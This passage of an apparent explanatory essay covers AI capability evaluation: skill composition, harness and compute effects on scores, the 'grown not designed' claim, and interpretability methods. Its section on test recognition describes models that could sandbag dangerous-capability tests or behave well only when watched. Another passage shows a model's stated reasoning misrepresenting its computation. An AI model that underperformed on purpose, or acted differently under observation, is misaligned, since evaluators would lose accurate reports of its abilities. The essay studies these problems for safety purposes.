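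Even a pair of skills that works together may stop working if one of them is replaced. The researchers trained some skills alongside particular partners, and the typical pair reached 98.0% on one model and 95.3% on another. They then replaced the partners with new versions trained separately on the same operations. Each new version scored at least 90% alone, but accuracy in combination fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. Testing each skill alone could not have distinguished the partners that worked from those that did not.

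These skills were artificial, and the models were far smaller than the leading ones. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) tested larger models on questions whose steps each model could solve separately. The smallest Llama 3 model failed to combine the steps on 72% of these questions, and the largest failed on 39%. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before answering, failed on 18%. So size and reasoning both help, though all of these models are now old.

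Newer systems show similar gaps. AISI tested GPT-5.5 on six narrow hacking tasks that would each take an expert over eight hours. The model solved five every time, and it also solved the sixth after AISI removed a limit on its budget. Yet it took over the simulated corporate network, which requires many such skills in sequence, in only 3 of 10 attempts. The length of the network attack may explain part of the difference, since it would take people about 20 hours, compared with 12 for the longest narrow task.

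In robotics the drop is larger. *ATOM-Bench* (2026) found that the control model Pi0.5 succeeded at 83.3% of single skills on one robot arm but only 15.8% of tasks that combined them. If failures were independent, a task would have to combine about ten skills to produce so large a drop. The benchmark's analysis also indicates that weak single skills are only part of the cause.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. During a long task, a system has to make decisions in situations that single-skill tests rarely or never present, such as continuing from its own earlier results. Even perfect scores on those tests don't limit how many errors it can make in such situations. In *Composition Collapse* (2026), two training recipes produced models that knew individual facts almost equally well but differed greatly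 in how well they combined them.

However, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) used GPT-4's and Claude 2's scores on simple benchmarks to accurately predict how well they would do on tests of multi-step work. But the method relied on a relationship estimated from weaker models that had taken both kinds of test. It also predicted averages over many tasks, which are easier to forecast than success at one particular combination. Scores on simple benchmarks can therefore replace some composite tests, but not all of them.

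Systems do worse on combinations than on single skills, but somebody who wanted to misuse a model could narrow that gap by dividing the task for it. In the digit experiment, splitting the task in two raised accuracy from under 8% to at least 88%, with no change in either skill. *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System* (2025) found that agents operating phones also do notably better when a person divides the task for them.

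### One model, two scores

A score earned without cheating is only a lower bound on a model's capability. How far the score falls short depends on the instructions, the computing budget and the harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools and memory.

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

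| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two best scores come from different levels of effort. Changing the harness changes the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by 45 points at high effort. Astra scored higher in the adapter with its reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

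The dispute over these harnesses began in July, with OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI found that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarised old material, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

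Evaluators disagree about which score describes the model. ARC Prize considers the Standard harness the fair basis for comparing companies, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. OpenAI recommends the settings it uses in its products, because they match how people use its models. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) takes a stricter view of outside support in general. If a system scores 90% with support and 45% without it, the paper counts only the 45% as capability and the rest as dependence.

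To compare two models, we need scores from the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. For judging risk, Astra's higher score matters more, because people who misuse a model will choose the harness that works best.

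The objection that Astra depends on the adapter is also weaker than it would be for a calculator or a search engine, because the adapter mainly lets Astra keep its own thoughts, as human players do. Still, the Standard harness usefully measures how well a model decides what to write down.

Harnesses affect other tests too. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding test SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own. The effect may be shrinking on some tasks. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), coding scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across harnesses, while scores for Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. A harness can also hide differences between models. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026),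 models tied when the harness handled every critical step.

### How much computing the test allows

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens, or small pieces of text, a model may process during a task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) raised these limits well beyond the usual levels. Scores rose by an average of 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 11.7 on FrontierMath, though the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. On HealthBench, a medical test, the gain was just 0.3 points. A low score may therefore reflect a low token limit on one test and a lack of ability on another.

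Models also do better with feedback. Letting them submit further answers to Humanity's Last Exam raised their success rate by 9.3 percentage points without feedback on whether an answer was right, and by 25.2 points with it. Hackers often get this kind of feedback automatically, because an attack either works or fails.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much the token budget can change an assessment of danger. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the leading models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 to 14 hours. No model completed the 32-step network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

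Published research often misses such gains. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites an audit of 4,766 papers that evaluate language models, in which the typical paper's results were 10.85 points behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is more than half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

### When models recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from usual. It might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, for example, or behave unusually well on a test of its conduct. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Given one random record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that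 company's older models.

The study measured whether models can recognise tests when asked. It did not measure how often they do so unprompted, or whether they then act differently. It also assumed that the models answered honestly, which is one reason researchers also look for signs of recognition in a model's internal computations.

A model that recognises a test of ability can fail on purpose, but it can't fake a success. Tests of conduct are more vulnerable because a model can easily behave well just for the test. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would not be reliable.

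### Narrowing the gaps

Evaluators can avoid testing all 120 triples of skills by starting from threat models. If a route to harm uses three skills, they can test that triple directly with a realistic task, as AISI does with its simulated networks. In their framework for Google DeepMind, Burnell and colleagues also hold that testing separate faculties cannot replace testing the whole workflow in which people will use a system. Developers' thresholds for cyber and biological risks are a coarser version of the same approach. Starting from threat models works only for dangers that somebody has imagined, so some of the 40 untested areas will remain untested.

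A safety margin allows for abilities that a test fails to bring out. Suppose a developer wants to add safeguards before a model's hacking horizon reaches 14 hours, but has the budget for only the test with 2.5 million tokens. On AISI's figures, a model with a 14-hour horizon would show a horizon of about 2 hours on that test, so the developer should act before the result reaches 2 hours. The right margin is hard to choose because AISI finds that newer models gain more from extra computing. A margin based on older models may therefore be too small, while a very large one would restrict many harmless systems.

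Repeating tests after release catches some of what the first round missed. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated network that the earlier version could not, and AISI notes that such jumps don't require a new model release. GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled without a new version, so a better harness or cheaper computing is also a reason to test again. But if a company finds a dangerous strength after release, it can withdraw only a model it hosts, not copies that people have already downloaded.

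Finally, evaluators can predict performance on tasks they have not run from what those tasks demand, as ADeLe does. Prunty and colleagues warn that their profiles describe models without the memory and tools that deployed agents have. Their test questions also include little long-term planning or interactive tool use, where they think current systems are weakest and differ most.

The computing budget a task needs is also partly predictable. In cybersecurity and software, AISI finds that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. If an agent needs 2 million tokens for a one-hour task, it should need between 16 and 40 million for a 20-hour one. Failing the longer task with a budget of 2.5 million tokens would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the agent could do it.

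## What it means that AI systems are grown rather than designed

Evaluators have to search for an AI system's abilities because nobody wrote them into it. IBM's engineers decided how Deep Blue would evaluate a chess position, whereas the engineers who train a language model choose its training conditions and find out afterwards what it can do. This is why many researchers describe AI systems as grown rather than designed.

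### Versions of the claim

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a saying he credits to his co-founder Chris Olah. Olah explained the idea in a 2021 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, saying that nobody knows how to write a program that classifies images well, but people can train a neural network to do it.

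Amodei writes that in ordinary software, a video game character speaks a line because a programmer put it there. But when an AI system summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it uses one word instead of another. He compares training to growing a plant. A gardener picks the species, water, light and trellis, which determine roughly where the plant will grow but not its exact shape. AI developers likewise pick the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the system's internal mechanisms emerge from these.

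Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a stronger version of the claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which has a chapter called "Grown, Not Crafted". *Why does gradient descent matter?*, part of the book's online supplement, explains that the code people write and can read is the machinery that adjusts the AI's numbers, rather than the AI itself. Experts know a lot about this machinery but very little about what the numbers do, so those who take the claim that nobody understands AI to be about the machinery can sincerely disagree with it. Yudkowsky and Soares also infer that engineers have far less power to shape how such a system behaves, which needs a separate argument.

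Olah describes the distinction between growing and designing as a matter of degree, while "Grown, Not Crafted" suggests a sharp division. Both depend on the factual claim that people set up the training but don't write the model's mechanisms. We can check this claim by going through how a language model is trained.

### What people choose at each step

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training a modern language model involves five steps.

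1. **Architecture.** Engineers decide how to arrange the calculation, usually as some variant of the Transformer, a design in which the processing of each word draws on the words before it. They specify every operation. They do not specify what any particular weight will contribute, and the weights start out as random numbers.
2. **Data.** Developers collect and filter trillions of words. They choose the sources, but not which patterns in the text the model will pick up.
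3. **Objective.** The model has to predict the next word. If it gave the actual next word a probability of *p*, its error, or loss, is −ln *p*. A probability of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61, and 0.5 gives 0.69. People choose this formula, which contains nothing about grammar, arithmetic or chess.
4. **Gradient updates.** For each weight, a program calculates the gradient, which is how steeply the loss would rise if the weight increased. It then replaces the weight with (old weight − learning rate × gradient). Suppose there is one weight *w* and the loss is (*w* − 3)². At *w* = 1 the gradient is −4, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the new weight is 1.4, and the loss falls from 4 to 2.56. A large model repeats this for billions of weights at once. People write the rule but do not choose the individual changes.
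5. **Post-training.** Developers train the model further on examples of following instructions and on human ratings. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers pick the problems and the scoring rule but not the method the model uses. If a scoring program accepts both an honest solution and a trick, the two earn the same reward.

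The claim that AI systems are grown rather than designed is correct, but people still decide and know a lot about them. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott distinguishes what developers know about a model from what they don't. They know its training objective, the training procedure, the final value of every weight and the exact operations that turn an input into a prediction. They lack a good theory of which abilities the training will produce, and they don't know how the weights produce those abilities.

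Trott illustrates both gaps with an imaginary machine made of cogs and levers. Engineers adjust it until it emits the right pattern of exhaust fumes for each input, then discover that it has also learned to drive. They did not intend it to drive, and although they can inspect every cog, they cannot tell which ones steer it.

### A model that solves hard puzzles and fails easy ones

Researchers can watch this process produce an uneven ability if the model is small enough. For *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (September 2026), the writer Aatish Bhatia trained a language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid to put them in order.

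Bhatia first invented a language with 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square, and a full stop that means the puzzle is solved. A sentence in this language lists the 16 squares of the starting board and then the tiles to move, in order. He generated a million random boards and had a conventional "teacher" algorithm solve each one. He then trained a GPT, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, only on the resulting sentences, to predict the next symbol.

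Before training, most of the model's moves were physically impossible. Afterwards, it solved 99.9% of new random boards. In 2,996 of 3,000 tests, it played the same moves the teacher would have played. In the other four, it found a different solution twice and failed twice. It could not have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards.

Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from being solved. The model made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed when the board was already solved and the right response was to stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

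The cause was the training data, which included almost no solutions that started from a nearly solved board. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards have a 28% chance of including at least one. Every training solution passes through nearly solved boards in its last few moves, but almost always after a long series of earlier moves.

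A person who could solve the hardest boards would find the easiest ones trivial, because people usually learn a puzzle's goal before they learn a method. But training rewarded the model only for continuing the teacher's sentences. Ashesh Rambachan, an economist at MIT, makes a similar point in IBM's *How smart is machine intelligence?* He finds it hard to imagine a person who can navigate New York without understanding its map, but in his research, generative models produced impressive outputs without learning the underlying structure of the world.

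The experiment demonstrates the problem in one tiny model, and adding easy boards to its training data would probably fix it. Leading models learn from far more varied data and are less likely to have such a simple gap, but they can still make mistakes that reflect their training. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize examined 160 attempts at its ARC-AGI-3 games by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that the models repeatedly mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Pong. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, which has a paddle and a ball. GPT-6 Astra has since done far better on these games.

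Bhatia could find the gap in his model because he knew exactly how he had made the boards. The developers of a large model have no such simple description of their data, so they can't easily work out which situations the data leaves out.

### Why the gaps fall where they do

The puzzle model failed because its training data lacked certain examples, and image generators may draw clocks at 10:10 for the same reason. Researchers have proposed more general explanations for the uneven abilities of large models.

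To explain why models are better at some tasks than others, Karpathy emphasises reinforcement learning. A computer can check a proof or run a program millions of times a day, so models can practise mathematics and coding on a scale that is impossible for essays or business strategy. This fits METR's finding that models do worse on tasks requiring judgment than on coding. But automatic checking cannot be the whole explanation. Models still read clocks poorly even though a computer can check their answers, and automated rewards improve an ability only if somebody decides to train it.

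Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, offer a mathematical account that covers all of training. Let *Cᵢ* measure ability *i*, let *g* be the gradient of the loss, and let η be the learning rate. The gain in the ability from one update is approximately

ΔCᵢ ≈ −η × (∇Cᵢ · g),

where ∇*Cᵢ* is the direction in which changing the weights would improve the ability fastest. An ability improves quickly if the changes that reduce the loss happen to improve it too, and slowly if they do not.

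Suppose a model has two weights, and each ability equals one of them. If the loss pushes the first weight up with a strength of 10 and the second with a strength of 1, a learning rate of 0.01 gives gains of 0.10 and 0.01. The first ability gets 91% of what Shu and Wei call the optimisation energy. If the developers then add a second objective that pushes the second weight up with a strength of 5, the gains become 0.10 and 0.06, and the first ability's share falls to 63%. If they must keep the update at its original size, both gains shrink, to about 0.086 and 0.052, and the first ability improves less than it did before the second objective was added.

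The theory predicts that scaling up a model under a narrow objective will leave its abilities uneven, and that adding an objective for a neglected ability can restore it. A University of Chicago study led by Xiaoyan Bai and Chenhao Tan, described in *এআই কেন সাধারণ গুণ করতে ভুল করে* in the Bengali-language magazine Kishor Alo, fits the second prediction. Models with standard training got under 1% of four-digit multiplications right, but accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers added a small training signal for keeping track of the running sum.

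However, Shu and Wei report no experiments, and their trade-off between abilities comes partly from their definitions. The shares always add up to 100%, so splitting mathematics into algebra and geometry would change every share without changing the model. They accept that no list of abilities is uniquely correct, and that abilities with shared structure can improve together, so training one need not hold back another. The large general factor in benchmark scores suggests that shared structure is common, or that developers work on many abilities at once.

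In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) look for the cause in the human data used for training. They use "cognitive dark matter" for brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it, such as monitoring one's own performance, changing strategy, learning throughout life, and forming new explanations. Text records little of the thinking that led to it. For example, a person who notices a mistake and starts again usually publishes only the final version, so a model trained on that version gets little evidence of how the person noticed the mistake.

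Researchers asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to build a web application for practising three chess positions in which White can win in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code but could not reliably complete the task, most often because they included invalid positions. The researchers also gave Anthropic's coding agent repeated feedback, but it never switched to the obvious remedy of checking the positions with a chess library the program had already loaded.

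The second piece of evidence concerns long tasks. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from an error, it completes 22-step tasks 80% of the time and 69-step tasks half the time. Its 80% horizon is about 0.32 of its 50% horizon, and this ratio is the same for any constant success rate per step. A lower ratio means that success falls off more slowly as tasks get longer.

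| | Ratio of 80% to 50% horizon | 50% horizon if the 80% horizon is one hour |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery from errors | 0.32 | 3.1 hours |
| Leading models since GPT-4 | about 0.2 | 5 hours |
| People | 0.04 | 25 hours |

Between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon grew 240-fold but the ratio barely changed. Mineault and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate at each step without getting much closer to humans at recovering from mistakes. Their argument is weakened by the human figure, which comes from only two points on a curve. A group that mixes skilled and unskilled people would also produce a low ratio, even if none of them corrected an error, because the skilled people would keep succeeding as tasks got longer.

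Mineault and colleagues sorted the 37 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reported when they launched GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro by the abilities they test. Almost none tested the functions that Mineault and colleagues consider missing from AI. If developers optimise for the abilities they measure, this lack of testing would help the gaps persist. But the classification is too coarse to predict particular failures, since it lists visual perception among the abilities AI has mastered, although models still misread clocks.

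They propose training models on eye-tracking data, recordings of people thinking aloud, and brain activity, starting with a test on about 500 hours of data. Nobody has shown that this would make a leading model less jagged. They acknowledge that ordinary AI research may close the gaps first. Models have recently become better at learning from repeated play of *Earthborne Rangers*, which suggests that it could.

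The three explanations are compatible. In each, an ability lags because training contains too little signal for it, but they imply different remedies: automatic checkers, extra objectives or records of human thought. If one of these remedies works for a given gap, that would be good evidence about the gap's cause, and for multiplication an extra objective was enough.

### What developers can predict

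If training were as unpredictable as the word "grown" may suggest, companies would be taking a blind gamble each time they spent a fortune on a larger model. They can in fact predict one quantity well. As models get bigger, their average loss falls along what Olah, in the interview with 80,000 Hours, called a "shockingly straight line" on a chart with logarithmic axes. Researchers call this regularity a scaling law. In its simplest form,

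loss = a × N⁻ᵇ,

where *N* is the number of weights and *a* and *b* are constants estimated from smaller models. If *b* is 0.05 and a model with a billion weights has a loss of 3.0, one with ten billion should have 2.67 and one with a hundred billion 2.38.

The average loss is much less informative about particular abilities. Suppose one word in a million in the training data is the answer to a multiplication, and a model's probability for the right answer rises from 1% to 99%. Its loss on those words falls from 4.6 to 0.01, but its average loss falls by less than 0.000005. The model would have become excellent at multiplication without any visible change in the scaling curve.

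This gap led to a dispute over whether abilities appear suddenly. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance but larger ones succeeded, and called such abilities emergent. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps could come from how researchers scored the tasks.

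Their argument applies, for example, to a ten-digit answer that earns credit only if every digit is right. If errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is the accuracy per digit raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per digit | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Accuracy per digit can improve steadily while the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply, so on this view the jump in the score doesn't reflect a sudden change inside the models.

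Later work has narrowed the dispute but not ended it. *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024) accurately forecast multi-step performance, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues. On the other side, Shu and Wei cite research on "grokking", in which a network performs poorly for a long period of training and then suddenly begins to generalise. They argue that smooth learning and abrupt results are compatible, because a steadily improving skill can cross the threshold a task requires.

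Steady progress on one measure can underlie a sudden jump on another, but this helps someone assessing risk only if they can see the steady progress in advance. An attacker needs the whole program to work, so the chance that every line is right matters more than accuracy on each line. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's models went from 0.43% with GPT-5.5 to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra within months. Some other measure might have shown steady progress between the two, but evaluators would have had to know beforehand to track it. The evidence therefore suggests that new models' abilities are only partly unpredictable. Developers can forecast average performance well, and some specific abilities once weaker models show signs of them, but they have no general method for listing what a new model will be able to do.

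### Objections to the claim

Engineers do more to shape AI systems than the word "grown" may suggest. They choose the architecture, filter the data, design the rewards and build the software around the model. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this takes skill. In *"Obvious" Insights Take Time*, part of their supplement, they note that even simple-looking insights in AI can take decades of work. The multiplication study shows how much engineering can do, since the researchers worked out what the model was failing to keep track of and trained it to do so.

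Yet even there, the researchers did not write the method the model used. In a related version that learned to multiply perfectly, they found that the model represented digits with wave-like patterns and combined partial results geometrically, according to Kishor Alo, although nobody had taught it to do either. By contrast, Deep Blue's builders could have explained the exact meaning of every number in their program, according to another page of the supplement, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* AI companies do a great deal of engineering to train their systems, but they design little of how those systems work internally.

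Another objection is that people have often used things they did not understand. Amodei's description of the present lack of understanding as "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" is therefore too strong. Surgeons have relied on anaesthesia since the 1840s, and Trott includes it among the things we understand less well than a toaster. Amodei himself lists economies among the systems that people understand in principle but not in detail.

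These precedents show that people can use a technology safely before they know how it works. But an anaesthetic stays the same, which helped doctors learn the right dose by observing its effects in many patients. AI companies replace their models every few months, and each new model may have abilities the last one lacked, so experience with one is a less reliable guide to the next. There is also far more behaviour to check, because AI does many different things while an anaesthetic has one main use.

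The comparison with living things is also imperfect. Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, remarks in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) that a gardener can raise a tomato plant without knowing how it works. But a tomato seed contains the genes for a tomato, while a network starts with random weights and gets nearly all its content from data that people selected. Developers can also copy a model exactly, read every weight, and return to an earlier stage of training, none of which a gardener can do with a plant.

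Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI engineers with parents, who know how to make a baby but not how its genes will shape its behaviour. They also use evolution as an analogy for training. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects that no engineer oversaw evolution or paused it to run tests and make changes, as AI developers do with training. The analogy therefore understates how much developers can correct during training, although they can correct only the faults they find.

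Training may also produce more orderly results than the growth metaphor implies. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah says that image-recognition networks with different architectures and training data develop many of the same internal features, and even the same connections between them. He compares this to the similar anatomies of different animals. If the pattern holds widely, researchers could apply some of what they learn from one model to others, and the structure that emerges from training would be less arbitrary than it sounds when Amodei describes it as unpredictable.

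Trott has mixed feelings about the metaphor. It quickly conveys how people can create something without fully understanding it, but it does not explain what they fail to understand or why. He prefers to say directly that engineers know what they train a model to do and how they train it, but not always why it ends up doing other things or how it does them.

This modest version of the claim survives all the objections because it is consistent with skilled engineering, scaling laws and precedents in medicine, and doesn't depend on AI systems resembling plants or evolution. It also applies to the smallest case, Bhatia's model. He chose every symbol in its language and the algorithm that generated all its training sentences, but he did not write the procedure it uses to play, which fails on a board a six-year-old could solve.

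## What growth by training means for interpretability

Nobody writes the procedures that a model learns in training, so researchers have to look for them afterwards. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations in terms people can understand. Behavioural tests record only a model's inputs and outputs. Looking inside could reveal how the model gets its answers, whether the same method will work on new cases, and whether the model has abilities it does not use.

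Knowing a model's method is especially useful for rare cases. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a one-layer model that learned to add five-digit numbers but failed on sums such as 77778 + 22222, where a carry has to pass through four more digits. If all digits are equally likely, about one sum in 22,000 has this form (0.45 × 0.1⁴). A test of 1,000 random sums would have less than a 5% chance of including one, but someone who knew how the model handled carries could have predicted the failure.

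Looking inside a model might also reveal abilities it didn't use. It could show whether an image generator that drew a clock at 10:10 when asked for a different time had encoded the requested time, or whether a model had failed a hacking test on purpose.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

A neuron in a language model is a unit whose activity is a single number. Most neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, apparently because models represent more concepts than they have neurons and so spread each concept over many of them. Researchers call this superposition. Because of it, they look for features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that often correspond to a concept people recognise.

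Suppose a network has two neurons and represents three concepts, with "dog" as the pattern (1, 0), "rain" as (0, 1) and "Paris" as (0.71, 0.71). If both neurons have an activity of 0.71, the text could be about Paris, or about a dog in the rain. A sparse autoencoder chooses between such readings by preferring the one with less total feature activity. It is a small network that rewrites the neurons' activities *x* as feature strengths *a* and then tries to reconstruct the original:

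a = f(W₁x), x̂ = W₂a.

Here *f* sets negative values to zero, and training adjusts the weights *W₁* and *W₂* to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ × (a₁ + a₂ + …).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises feature activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Both readings of our example reconstruct the activities perfectly, but "Paris" needs a total feature strength of 1, while "dog" and "rain" together need 1.42, so the autoencoder selects "Paris". This is usually sensible, because most texts involve few of the concepts a model represents, but it would be wrong for a text about a dog in the rain.

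Anthropic used the method to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case these features cover at most about 3%. The features affect behaviour. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

### Attribution graphs

A list of active features does not explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, map the steps with an attribution graph, which they build as follows:

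1. They train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts what a block of neurons will output from what goes into it. Putting transcoders in place of the neurons gives a "replacement model" made of features.
2. For one particular prompt, they correct the replacement model's errors and copy the original model's attention, which determines which earlier words each word draws on. The outputs of the two models then match exactly.
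3. They draw a graph that connects the words of the prompt, the active features, the error corrections and the possible outputs. Each connection shows a contribution, equal to the activity of the source feature times the strength of its link to the target.
4. They remove the less important parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.
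5. They suppress or swap features in the original model and check whether its behaviour changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because two models can produce the same output in different ways. Without the corrections, the best replacement for a small test model chose the same next word as the original on only half of a set of fairly difficult prompts.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. The graph showed "Dallas" activating "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activating "Austin", which suggests the model was not just recalling a similar sentence it had memorised. The graph also showed a more direct shortcut. When the researchers replaced the Texas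 features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. *ADAG* (2026) reports that other researchers found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model.

In a medical example, the prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and several other symptoms, and the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt did not mention it. Suppressing them made the model suggest asking about appetite instead, which fits another possible diagnosis. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) takes this as evidence that the model reached its answer by an understanding-like process rather than a superficial one. However, the example was a textbook case, and Lindsey and colleagues caution against trusting models' medical answers on this basis.

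### How a Claude model adds 36 and 59

To find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds, the researchers recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 addition problems using two numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted it on a grid, with one number along each side. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 appears as 200 regularly spaced dots.

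The attribution graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths, which run in parallel.

| Stage | Rough path | Last-digit path |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
| Combining the two | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

Neither path gives the answer alone, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The model has memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people have, but it does not carry a 1 as children learn to do. Carrying is unnecessary as long as the rough estimate is within 5 of the true sum. If this account is right, a bad estimate should produce answers that are wrong by exactly ten, such as 85 or 105, so researchers who know the mechanism can predict which errors to look for.

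The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for this longer conversation contained the same rough and last-digit features as before. The model's explanation was false, but not necessarily a lie. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data and learned to add through a separate process, so the two didn't have to match.

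This is a problem for monitoring AI systems by reading their written reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues warn that such reasoning often misrepresents what happens inside the model. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

The addition example also provides evidence about new cases, because the model uses the same machinery in contexts that look nothing like arithmetic. The feature for 6 + 9 was active in an astronomical table, where a measurement began at minute 6 and previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next entry should be minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model predicted the year of publication by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. Swapping in the feature for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. How the model recognises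 that a citation calls for addition remains unknown.

Other models may add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, and they propose that the models add with a "Clock" algorithm. On a clock face with ten hours, moving 9 steps forward from 6 lands on 5, the last digit of 15. This could be the last-digit path described differently or a separate method, so researchers cannot assume that an explanation of one model applies to another.

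Attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even in those examples, the graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does. The graphs also copy the model's attention without explaining it, so they show what information moved between words but not why it moved.

### Concepts a model could put into words

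A newer method gives up on tracing every step and looks for concepts the model is ready to talk about. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A small change to a model's activity *h* at an intermediate layer changes its activity at the final layer, and so the words it is likely to produce. The researchers averaged this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts to get a matrix *J* for each layer:

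J = average of ∂h_final/∂h, word scores = softmax(W × norm(Jh)).

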